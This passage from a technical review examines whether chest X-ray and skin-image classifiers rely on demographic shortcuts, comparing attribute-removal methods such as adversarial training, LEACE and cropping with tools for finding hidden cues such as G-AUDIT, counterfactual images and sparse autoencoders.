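Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. They didn't test any correction, though William Lotter had reduced a racial gap in missed disease by using separate cut-offs for different X-ray views. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already objected that using a cut-off for each racial group would require the hospital to know every patient's race, that the cut-offs would be unreliable for small groups, and that their number would multiply with each attribute added.

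### Where the results agree and clash

The evidence that models use an attribute when they diagnose is strongest for age. Changing how strongly networks encoded age changed their fairness in Brown's biased data, and training methods that accounted for age closed a large gap in Yang's data. Kim's removal experiments also showed more reliance on age than on race. Age is also the attribute for which Lotfinia's models differed in ranking as well as in errors. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by age in 64 of the 117 models. Some of this use is surely legitimate, because age affects the probability of many diseases.

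For race, the results appear to conflict. Brown's team found a shortcut in the detection of enlarged hearts, but Kim and colleagues found that removing race from embeddings lowered the AUROC by only 0.0015. This is partly because Brown's team counted errors at a cut-off, while Kim's team measured AUROC, which is barely affected by the kind of shift in one group's scores that changes those error counts.

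Suppose the whole six-point gap in wrongly cleared patients in Glocker's figures came from a network adding a fifth of a standard deviation to Black patients' scores. If a fifth of the patients were Black, removing that constant would change the overall AUROC by only about 0.001. We would therefore expect Kim's result whether race had little effect on diagnosis or enough to produce the entire gap.

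Lotfinia's results leave the same question open, because a shared cut-off explains how different scores lead to unequal errors but not why the scores differ. The false-alarm gap was just as large when the team used an image network with random weights, so models can produce it without having learned anything about race in earlier training. But Glocker's probes found that embeddings from random weights still contain some information about race, which the disease classifier could have used. The gap also remained significant in 88 of the 117 models when the team compared patients of similar age from the same hospital, X-rayed in the same view. That leaves the use of race, differences in illness within those groups, and errors in the labels as possible causes.

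## Experiments that remove the attribute

If a model relies on race to diagnose patients, removing information about race should change its diagnoses. Researchers have tried removing attributes to test this, to make models fairer, and to protect patients' privacy. They can remove an attribute during training, from the finished embedding, or from the image before the model receives it.

### Adversarial training

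Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which learns to predict the attribute from the disease network's embedding. The disease network then trains on a combined loss,

*L* = *L*(disease) − *λL*(attribute),

where *λ* sets how much the attribute matters. The minus sign means that the network lowers its loss by making the adversary's predictions worse. *L*(attribute) alone trains the adversary, so the two pull the embedding in opposite directions.

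*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a simple way to do this, the gradient reversal layer. The layer passes the embedding to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the gradients that come back during training by −1. Brown's shortcut testing works similarly, with an adjustable number in place of −1.

An adversary's accuracy can fall to chance while the embedding still contains the information. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) reports an adversary that finished at 49.0 percent accuracy, while a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished embeddings, reached 56.0 percent. The embedding keeps changing while the adversary learns, so a poor final score may only mean that the adversary has not adapted to the latest changes. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026)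 describes the same problem in models that predict age, where a new linear probe still recovered much of the information that adversarial training was meant to remove.

Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, compared ordinary training, adversarial training and their own new method on 34,809 CheXpert test images. The new method trains one network with separate outputs for disease and for attributes, penalises any correlation between the two, and encourages similar representations for patients who have the same diagnosis but belong to different groups. The table shows averages across four diagnostic tasks. The error gap covers eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity.

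| | Ordinary | Adversarial | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicting age group | 72.3% | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Accuracy of predicting sex | 86.2% | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy of predicting ethnicity | 62.0% | 61.9% | 59.4% |
| Gap in error rates (percentage points) | 15.4 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| AUROC for disease | 0.838 | 0.818 | 0.834 |

Adversarial training made diagnosis worse and removed almost none of the information about the attribute. The new method cut the error gap by almost a third even though sex was still easy to predict, so a model can evidently become fairer while still encoding the attribute.

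*AdFair-CLIP* (Yi, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result for adversarial training, applied to a model that learns from X-rays paired with radiology reports. The largest difference in error rates between racial groups fell from 15.8 to 6.0 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 57.8 to 60.9 percent. However, the test set had only 450 images, balanced by race and spread over five diseases. With about 30 images per disease in each racial group, a single image changes a detection rate by more than three percentage points. Yi and colleagues also didn't check whether a newly trained classifier could still predict race.

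### Linear concept erasure

Concept erasure leaves the network alone and edits its embeddings. In *LEACE* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues give an exact formula for doing this with the smallest possible change. LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. It replaces each embedding *x* with

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the average embedding. The matrix *W* whitens the embeddings, which means it rescales and rotates them so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* keeps only the directions correlated with the attribute, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula therefore subtracts the part of the embedding that is linearly related to the attribute.

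For an attribute with two groups, such as sex, the formula reduces to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *s*(*x*)*δ*,

where *δ* is the difference between the two groups' average embeddings and *s*(*x*) is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. LEACE chooses the weights so that *s* is exactly 1 higher on average in one group than in the other. Subtracting *s*(*x*)*δ* therefore makes the two averages equal. Once someone has calculated *δ* and the weights from labelled patients, they can erase sex from a new patient's embedding without knowing the patient's sex.

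Belrose's team uses the term "linear guardedness" to mean that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a predictor that gives everyone the same answer. They proved that this holds for cross-entropy and every other convex loss if and only if the group averages are equal.

The guarantee does not cover non-linear classifiers. Suppose one entry of the embedding is 0 for every woman, −1 for half of the men and +1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both sexes, so LEACE leaves the entry unchanged, but a classifier that checks whether the entry is 0 can identify every patient's sex.

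The guarantee also applies only to the data used to calculate the formula, so the group averages will differ slightly on new patients. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) show that this difference tends to be larger when the embedding has more entries and smaller when the formula is calculated from more patients.

### Erasing age, race and sex from chest X-ray embeddings

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to test whether removing demographic information makes models fairer or protects patients' privacy. They used frozen embeddings from BiomedCLIP, the everyday-image model DINOv2, and the chest X-ray model RAD-DINO. They sampled 15,000 patients each from CheXpert and the NIH collection. For each setup, they trained 200 small disease classifiers, or heads, on the embeddings. The heads were either linear or had one hidden layer. Each was trained on a random half of 10,500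 patients, and each of these patients was in the training data of exactly 100 heads.

The team then erased age, race and sex together from the CheXpert embeddings of BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO and trained new probes. The table gives each probe's AUROC before and after erasure.

| Embedding and probe | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.893 → 0.564 |
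| BiomedCLIP, non-linear | 0.820 → 0.561 | 0.683 → 0.591 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.998 → 0.683 |
| RAD-DINO, non-linear | 0.853 → 0.692 | 0.804 → 0.666 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

Erasure removed most of the information about sex that a linear probe could use, but a non-linear probe could still predict sex from RAD-DINO embeddings almost perfectly.

Even the linear probe still scored 0.683 for sex on RAD-DINO. Askari and Golnari suggest this is because they calculated the erasure from single X-rays but ran the probes on each patient's average embedding. The score of 0.442 for age is below chance, probably also because of the method. LEACE had made the group averages equal across all patients, including those in the probe's test set. An age group that is slightly above average in the training set must therefore be slightly below average in the test set,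 so a probe that learned the training pattern will get the test set wrong.

Erasure clearly affected fairness. The next table shows how much more often heads with a hidden layer labeled ill patients "no finding" in each group than in the comparison group.

| Group (compared with) | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 (60 to 80) | 16.7 → 5.4 points | 13.6 → 10.1 points |
| 40 to 60 (60 to 80) | 8.6 → 3.5 points | 6.9 → 5.1 points |
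| Black patients (White patients) | 9.5 → 4.4 points | 10.6 → 9.6 points |

Diagnostic AUROC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. The evidence for race is still inconclusive, because the reduction in the gap on BiomedCLIP could be due to chance and the gap on RAD-DINO hardly changed.

The smaller age gaps may not mean better care for young patients. LEACE tends to make a classifier's average score equal across age groups. Young patients are more often healthy, so their average score for "no finding" should be higher, and erasure lowers it. The classifier then wrongly clears fewer ill young patients, but it probably also flags more healthy ones. The results for patients over 80 fit this explanation. BiomedCLIP's heads wrongly cleared them 2.7 points less often than the comparison group before erasure, and 3.5 points more often afterwards. False alarm rates would settle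 the question, but the study doesn't report them.

Erasure did not improve privacy, as measured by membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a patient's record was in the training data. For the RAD-DINO heads with a hidden layer, the attack had an AUROC of 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after it. For the other three combinations of embedding and head, the change was at most 0.002. Within each model, patients whose age, race or sex was easier to infer were no more vulnerable to the attack than others in any of 72 comparisons on CheXpert. The design of the head had a much larger effect than erasure, with a linear head on RAD-DINO lowering the attack's AUROC to 0.694 without making diagnosis worse.

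These results have several limits. Askari and Golnari calculated the erasure from all patients, including those in the test set, so it would probably be less complete on new ones. The confidence intervals for the fairness changes are based on only three repetitions. RAD-DINO's original training data included CheXpert images. The team tested erasure only on CheXpert, and the age gaps in the NIH data followed a different pattern. They kept the foundation models frozen, so the findings may not apply to retrained models. Because non-linear information remained, the privacy result doesn't show what complete removal would do.

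### When the attribute and the disease go together

Removing an attribute is harder when it is closely linked to the disease. Zech's team had warned about the chest tube shortcut, and He and colleagues studied it in 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Experts had marked every tube and collapsed lung on these X-rays. About 88 percent of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without a tube.

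Erasing the tube from RAD-DINO embeddings with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. This drop follows from LEACE's guarantee that, after erasure, any linear score has the same average in patients with and without a tube. Because collapsed lung is eight times as common in patients with a tube, a linear classifier can satisfy the guarantee only by lowering those patients' scores or by separating ill from healthy patients less well. After erasure, the classifier still distinguished untreated collapsed lungs from healthy patients without a tube with an AUROC of 0.81, but the AUROC for treated ones was only about 0.61, even though they had been easier to detect before erasure.

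The erasure did not hide the tube very well either. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best classifiers still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. A classifier that was not given the diagnosis predicted the tube from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.804, lower than the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone. A hospital that made only this comparison might wrongly conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

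He and colleagues therefore modified LEACE to remove only the differences between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis. The linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lung recovered to 0.865, and the tube was no easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis (0.767). The evidence comes from one disease and one attribute, and each test set contained only 34 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung. The method also requires someone to choose the diagnosis in advance, which is a drawback for embeddings meant to serve many purposes.

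Another common method, used by Kim and colleagues, subtracts from each embedding whatever a linear formula predicts from the attribute. In the chest-tube data, this made the tube easier for a non-linear classifier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising its AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 over the original embeddings. The subtraction removes the disease difference between patients with and without a tube along with the tube signal, which separates the embeddings of patients with the same diagnosis by whether they have a tube.

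### Cropping and masking the X-ray

Image preprocessing needs no attribute labels. Sutariya and Petersen trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect disease on 34,400 MIMIC-CXR images, using three kinds of preprocessing. Masking blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping kept only a rectangle containing both lungs, and CLAHE evened out the contrast in small tiles. They then probed each network's embeddings to test whether they encoded race. The table gives averages over five training runs.

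| | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Disease, Boston | Disease, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preprocessing | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Cropping looks best, since it lowered the AUROC for predicting race at Stanford by 0.03 and hardly affected diagnosis. Masking lowered that AUROC further but made diagnosis at Stanford clearly worse. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce "racial shortcut learning".

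In Boston, where the probe was trained, cropping did not reduce the race information in the embeddings. The drop at Stanford may therefore mean that the probe transferred less well between hospitals, not that the embeddings contained less information. Training a probe on Stanford embeddings could distinguish between these explanations. The study also did not test whether the disease predictions used race. With cropping, the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford but rose from 0.033 to 0.035 in Boston.

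The starting point was also unusually low, since Glocker's probes had predicted race from disease networks at almost 0.80. Sutariya and Petersen averaged over four racial groups instead of three. They had also already used only frontal X-rays, kept one image per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped the images in training. Preprocessing might have a larger or smaller effect in a network trained without those precautions.

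### The case against forced invariance

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) that completely removing the attribute would be undesirable even if it worked. If nobody can predict a patient's group from the embedding better than chance, the embeddings must have the same distribution in every group. The model's predictions depend only on the embedding, so they must also have the same distribution in every group. The model then has to flag the same share of patients in each group, even if the disease is more common in some groups than in others.

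Take two groups of 100 patients. Ten patients in group A and 30 in group B have the disease. Suppose the model flags 20 percent of each group. In group B it flags 20 people, so it misses at least 10 of the 30 who are ill, a third of them. In group A it also flags 20 people, of whom at least 10 are healthy. These are the results of the best possible model, and choosing a different share only moves the errors around:

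| Share flagged in each group | Fewest errors in group A | Fewest errors in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 20 missed |
| 20% | 10 false alarms | 10 missed |
| 30% | 20 false alarms | none |

The error rates in the two groups always add up to at least 20 percent, the difference in how common the disease is between them. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof that this holds in general for two groups and a yes-or-no diagnosis.

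A weaker requirement avoids this problem by matching the distribution of embeddings across groups only among patients with the same diagnosis. The model may then flag more people in group B. But Petersen and colleagues point out that a diagnosis covers mild and severe cases. If patients in one group tend to reach hospital later and sicker, the model has to give their severe cases the same embeddings as milder cases in the other group. Patients with similar disease would then get different risk scores because of their group, which invariance is meant to prevent.

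Petersen and colleagues also note that invariance describes a model on one dataset. A model whose distributions match across groups in one hospital can lose that match in another, which may be part of why fairness corrections often fail at new hospitals. Encoding an attribute can also be useful, because a network might learn the physical features that matter for a diagnosis on a continuous scale. This could suit mixed-race patients better than a rule based on recorded categories, though Petersen and colleagues admit that this picture is idealised.

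Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They call removal effective if it takes out attribute information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it loses nothing useful for diagnosis. They prove that removal can't be both when the test patients resemble the training patients. They assume that a well-trained network keeps attribute information only if it helps predict the label. Information that helps in training also helps on similar test patients, so removing it must lose something useful for diagnosis.

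The assumption is questionable, because real networks keep information they don't need, as Glocker's probes showed. Removing that information might be harmless, but it still would not make diagnosis more accurate on similar patients.

Jones and colleagues compared adversarial removal with ordinary training in 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and eye photographs. When the test patients resembled the training patients, adversarial removal was not clearly better for any of the 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. It harmed performance most where the attribute was hard to detect, perhaps because its traces were more mixed up with signs of disease.

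### When the link is spurious

People who favour removal point out that test patients often differ from the training patients. If a link between sex and a disease exists only because of how one hospital collected its images, removing information about sex should help the model at other hospitals.

Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, deliberately linked sex to disease in their training data. They selected CheXpert images so that 95 percent showed either a healthy woman or a man with fluid around the lungs. They then tested several methods on images with the same link, with no link, and with the link reversed.

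| Method | Same link | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.458 |
| Adversarial training | 0.955 | 0.849 | 0.674 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.877 |
| Rebalanced training data | not comparable | 0.900 | 0.798 |

The mutual-information penalty splits the embedding into a part for disease and a part for sex, and penalises an estimate of how much each part reveals about the other. It lowered AUROC by 0.047 on data where disease and sex were still linked, and raised it by 0.119 on data where they were not. It also removed the most information about sex from the disease part. A simple classifier could predict sex from that part with 56 percent accuracy, compared with 77 percent after ordinary training and 68 percent after adversarial training.

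These results are compatible with the proof by Jones and colleagues, which rules out a benefit without a drawback only when training and test patients are alike. Their experiments also found benefits when the test patients differed from the training patients, but only in some cases. They added one of three biases to one group's training data: altered images, missing cases or wrong labels. Adversarial removal helped when the images were altered and the attribute was easy to read from them. It did little for the other two biases, and it made results worse when the attribute was hard to read.

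The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often a link is spurious. A metal token on the film is an easy case, because it can't cause pneumonia. Age is much harder, since it changes both the image and the probability of disease, and a dataset can also exaggerate its effect. None of the removal methods can separate the real part of such a link from the false part, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which part to remove.

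A developer who knows that a link is spurious may not need to remove the attribute. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, repeating images of the rarer combinations until all four combinations were equally common gave most of the benefit, with an AUROC of 0.900 when there was no link. Petersen and colleagues also recommend balancing the training data, and collecting more data from groups on which a model does badly. They think removal is more promising when a new hospital has images but no diagnoses, because developers can't rebalance by diagnosis there.

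## Finding learned features that nobody has labelled

Researchers need to know which patients have an attribute before they can erase it, probe for it or compare error rates between groups. Hospitals record sex and often race, but rarely whether a patient wore eyeliner or a surgeon had marked the skin. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a certified melanoma network that gave higher scores to moles with surgical ink marks around them, which raised its false-alarm rate from 15.9 to 54.2 percent.

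People have often found such cues by luck. Zech's team looked through the images and learned that two departments at Mount Sinai used different X-ray machines. Several methods make the search more systematic, but all still depend on somebody recognising what they find.

### Screening everything a dataset records

In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University describes a dataset that combines photographs from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. Doctors at the cancer clinic often include a ruler in their photographs to track tumour growth, so a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer.

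Unberath's group and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool called G-AUDIT to look for such links before anyone trains a diagnostic model. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the tool's publication in July 2026. An earlier preprint, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), explains how the tool gives each recorded attribute two scores.

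**Utility** measures how much the attribute *A* reveals about the diagnosis *Y*. It is based on mutual information,

MI(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, for example, knowing the hospital removes about a third of the uncertainty about the pneumonia label. The tool then adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce and for the number of categories.

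**Detectability** measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The tool trains networks to predict the attribute and gets each image's prediction from a network that did not train on that image. It then calculates the mutual information between the predicted and true values.

If the disease changes the image and is also linked to the attribute, a network could predict the attribute by recognising the disease. For example, it could predict age by recognising a disease of old age. G-AUDIT handles this by training separate networks on patients with and without the disease, so that neither network can use the diagnosis to predict the attribute.

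Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, with the diagnoses reduced to malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

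The biggest risks were the year and the original size of the image. The team had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network must have inferred the original size from other traces, probably of the camera or clinic.

A utility of 0.05 is large enough to matter. If half of the patients have a disease, an attribute that agrees with the diagnosis 63 percent of the time has a utility of about 0.05. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues inserted an artificial marker into the images, linked it to the diagnosis about as strongly as the year was, and trained a network. When they reversed the link in the test images, the AUROC was about 0.2 lower. That is close to a worst case, since the marker was perfectly visible and a link is unlikely to reverse completely in real hospitals.

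The score of zero for skin colour means that skin colour did not help to predict malignancy in this collection, so a model would have gained little accuracy from using it as a shortcut. The model could still miss more cancers on dark skin than on light skin, for instance because it was trained on few examples of dark skin.

G-AUDIT's main weakness is that it can score only attributes recorded in the dataset. The ISIC audit had no column for rulers, so it could flag them only indirectly, through image size or year. Drenkow and colleagues say the tool would automatically detect problems like watermarks and chest drains, which researchers had previously found by hand, but this is true only if the dataset records them.

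The tool also can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate clue such as age. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, limits its warning to attributes that are causally irrelevant to the diagnosis, and a doctor has to judge which attributes are irrelevant.

### Why saliency maps miss diffuse signals

A saliency map needs no list of attributes. It colours each pixel according to its influence on the model's output *f*. In the simplest version, the influence of pixel *xᵢ* is

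*sᵢ* = |∂*f* / ∂*xᵢ*|,

the amount by which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If a network relies on a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, the corner may light up, and anyone can see the problem.

If the network relies on the average brightness of the whole image, every pixel gets the same tiny score because each contributes equally to the average. The resulting map is flat, but software usually stretches a map's values to fill the colour scale, which can make small random differences look like a pattern.

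Race in chest X-rays is roughly this kind of diffuse signal, since networks could predict it from many parts of the image. A map might highlight the collarbones in one patient and the lower ribs in another without identifying the cue in either.

Even a correct map shows the "where" but not the "what", as Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues put it in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023). A bright patch over the heart could mean that the model responds to the heart's size, its outline or the exposure of the film.

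Some saliency maps do not even show correctly which parts of an image the model used. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which certain maps stayed the same after the model's weights were replaced with random ones, so those maps can't be describing what the model learned. They also cite a study in which common explanation methods did not reliably reveal a false signal that researchers had planted in the training data. A map with nothing suspicious on it is therefore very weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

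### Changing the image and asking what changed

A counterfactual image is a real image altered so that the model's prediction changes. If a network classifies an image of an eye as healthy but a version with paler eyelids as anaemic, a doctor can compare the two and name the difference without having suspected the eyelids in advance.

Lang and colleagues at Google did this in four stages:

1. They trained a classifier for a task, such as predicting low haemoglobin from a photograph of the outside of the eye.
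2. They trained StylEx, an image generator, to reproduce each photograph in a way that also reproduced the classifier's output. This pushed the generator to represent the details to which the classifier responds.
3. They raised and lowered each of the generator's internal settings and kept those that most often changed the classifier's predicted probability by more than 0.15.
4. They showed the altered images to a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists, who described each change and proposed explanations.

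The haemoglobin classifier was a retrained version of the one Babenko's team built, and it had an AUROC of 0.79. One setting made the blood vessels on the eye less prominent and raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, which matches what doctors know about anaemia. Another setting thickened the patient's eyeliner and also raised the probability.

Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the same setting also raised the classifier's predicted probability that the patient was female. The panel concluded that the classifier had probably learned make-up as a sign of sex and age. No probe would have found this, because no dataset labelled eyeliner. The study doesn't measure how much of the AUROC of 0.79 came from make-up.

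The team also examined a classifier trained to predict from a chest X-ray whether a patient was Black (AUROC 0.96). More conspicuous bones raised the predicted probability, while larger upper lungs and higher collarbones lowered it. Bones can't be the whole explanation, because Gichoya's networks still predicted race after the brightest parts of the X-ray were made a uniform grey.

The height of the collarbones in the image probably reflects how technicians take the X-ray. Collarbones appear higher in bedside images, and White patients made up a larger share of the bedside images than of the standing ones in this training set. The panel had expected the opposite, because Black patients are more often hospitalised. The explanation fits Lotter's finding that camera position contributes to the prediction of race, though the panel also considered spinal curvature as a factor.

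In a similar audit by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), dermatologists compared altered images of melanomas and harmless spots that resemble them. According to Rahman and colleagues, the five audited classifiers relied on pigment patterns within the spot, as dermatologists do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, reports that one classifier had wrongly linked hairy skin to melanoma.

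### When the altered images mislead

Lang and colleagues report that some changes were clearly visible in an animation but that nobody on their expert panel could name or explain them. The paper is inconsistent about even a simple change in exposure. According to the abstract, underexposed chest X-rays raised the predicted probability of an abnormality, but according to the results section, overexposed, darker ones did.

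The generator may also alter features irrelevant to the classifier. *TACE* (2024) reports that StylEx often changes the shape of the organ, producing anatomy that does not correspond to any real condition. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) objects that generators need a lot of data and are sensitive to how researchers train them. It proposes a method without a generator, arguing that an audit needs a nearby image that the classifier classifies as diseased, even if a more realistic one exists. This removes one source of error, but a doctor may find it hard to interpret a change that affects the classifier's output but has no clear medical meaning.

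Realistic images are not enough either. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, experts judged altered retinal images to be realistic. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* went further and tested altered tissue images on three other classifiers. Their predictions of MSI, a genetic feature of tumours, moved in the intended direction, which makes it unlikely that the changes merely exploited a quirk of one network. But all three classifiers were trained on the same bowel-cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, where staining differs recognisably between hospitals, so they could all rely on the same shortcut.

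Rahman and colleagues tested a counterfactual audit on classifiers for which they already knew the right answer. Their generator had seven adjustable settings, one for each skin feature on a checklist doctors use for melanoma. Because they chose these features in advance, the audit could not reveal an unknown one. It could still show how far to trust altered images, and the team ran into problems before the audit began.

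About four in five of the first generated images had colours outside the normal range for real photographs, because the random noise the generator started from set the overall colour. Changing colour alone shifted the melanoma classifiers' output, so an auditor using those images could have mistaken an effect of the generator for an effect of a skin feature. After the team corrected the noise, between 7 and 13 percent of the images had colours outside the normal range.

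The settings also interfered with one another. Turning up the pigmentation setting raised a separate measure of bluish-white haze by 7.2 standard deviations, more than twice its effect on pigmentation.

The researchers then trained control classifiers to detect one known feature each. The first control for haze failed because its classifier had learned blood vessels instead. Haze was so rare that patients with high and low haze values differed more in their vessels than in haze. After the team paired images that were similar in every other measured feature, the audit identified the right feature in all 16 controls, which covered four features. Concept activation vectors, a method for finding a named feature as a direction in the network's internal numbers, succeeded in 11 of the 16.

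The most useful check was to run the audit on 18 classifiers trained on shuffled melanoma labels, which could not have learned anything about melanoma. Even so, 13 percent of the tests on them showed a statistically significant positive effect, and four of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors under the audit's original rule. Without such a comparison, an auditor could easily report a learned feature in a classifier that had learned nothing.

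One result, for pigmentation, survived the comparison with the shuffled-label classifiers. Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on the main dataset, multiplying the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23 on average. Relative to the normal spread of each classifier's scores, the effect was about four times as large as in the shuffled-label classifiers. But the setting used to increase pigmentation also changed haze and colour, so the classifiers may not have been responding to pigmentation alone.

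### Grouping a model's mistakes

Researchers can also start from the patients a model gets wrong. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes three ways to find hidden subgroups. In schema completion, experts list the subgroups that might matter and label them. In error auditing, they look through the model's mistakes for a pattern. In algorithmic measurement, software does the search, for example by clustering images with similar embeddings and checking whether any cluster has an unusual error rate.

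The study applies this to collapsed lungs and chest drains, the shortcut that Zech's team had warned about. An invented example shows why the drain is easy to overlook. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, and a network detects 95 percent of those 800 but only 60 percent of the other 200. Its overall detection rate is a respectable 88 percent, but 80 of the 120 patients it misses have no drain. Someone who looked at the missed X-rays together might well notice that most show no drain.

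Clustering can produce false alarms. If software divides those 1,000 patients into 50 random clusters of 20, and the network has the same 12 percent chance of missing each patient, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one cluster will have a miss rate of 30 percent or more. Researchers therefore need to check a suspicious cluster on new patients.

Auditors may also miss a feature that the model really has learned. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* points out that error auditing depends on what the auditor can see. Few people could notice a faint difference in grain shared by a group of X-rays.

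A deeper problem is that clustering a model's errors can reveal a shortcut only if the test set includes patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If every patient with a collapsed lung in the test set had a drain, a network that only detected drains would make few errors, leaving little to cluster. The method therefore works better on data from several hospitals than on data from the hospital whose images trained the model.

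### Sparse autoencoders

The numbers in an embedding are hard to interpret because each one usually reflects several properties of the image. One number might rise with the size of the heart, the presence of a pacemaker and the contrast of the film. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate these properties by rewriting the embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero.

For an embedding *z*, it calculates

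*h* = ReLU(*Ez* + *b*) and *ẑ* = *Dh* + *c*,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to reduce

‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + *λ* Σ*ⱼ hⱼ*.

The first part of this loss rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing the embedding accurately, and the second penalises it for using many entries. An embedding of 1,024 numbers might become a list of 8,192, with only a few dozen above zero for any one X-ray. Each entry is a candidate feature. Researchers look at the X-rays where an entry is highest to find out what it represents. If nearly all of them show a pacemaker, "pacemaker" is a plausible name for the feature.

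An autoencoder needs no labels for disease or patient attributes, so it could in principle find a cue that nobody had thought of. As with a probe, finding a feature does not show that a disease model uses it. To test that, researchers can set the feature's entry to zero, reconstruct the embedding and pass it to the prediction layer. They should compare the resulting prediction with one from a reconstruction that keeps the entry, because reconstruction is imperfect and may itself change the diagnosis.

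The method suits features that most images lack, such as a pacemaker. It represents each image as a list made mostly of zeros, which suits overall brightness poorly because brightness varies in every image. If the signal for race is spread over dozens of weak cues, a researcher reading through the list would find no entry that looked like race, even if the autoencoder separated every cue perfectly.

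The choice of *λ* and the length of the list also affect which features appear, and retraining from a different random start can change the list. A feature that appears in several runs is more credible than one that appears once.

### What a clean result would justify

Suppose a developer runs each of these tests on a pneumonia model and finds nothing suspicious.

| Test | What the developer could claim | What could still be there |
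|---|---|---|
| G-AUDIT | No recorded attribute is both closely linked to pneumonia and easy to read from the images | Unrecorded attributes, and combinations of weak ones |
| Saliency maps | No obvious local marker appeared in the images examined | Diffuse signals, or a cue in the same place as the disease |
| Counterfactual images | The experts recognised no improper cue among the changes the generator produced | Cues the generator can't draw or the experts can't name |
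| Clustering of errors | No cluster in the test data had a clearly higher error rate | Shortcuts that work throughout the test data |
| Sparse autoencoder | No feature that reviewers could interpret looked improper | Features that reviewers couldn't interpret, and signals spread over many entries |

People who inspect images for improper cues can miss rare ones if they look at too few images. If a cue appears in 1 percent of X-rays, a reviewer who examines 100 random X-rays has a 37 percent chance of seeing none that contain it.

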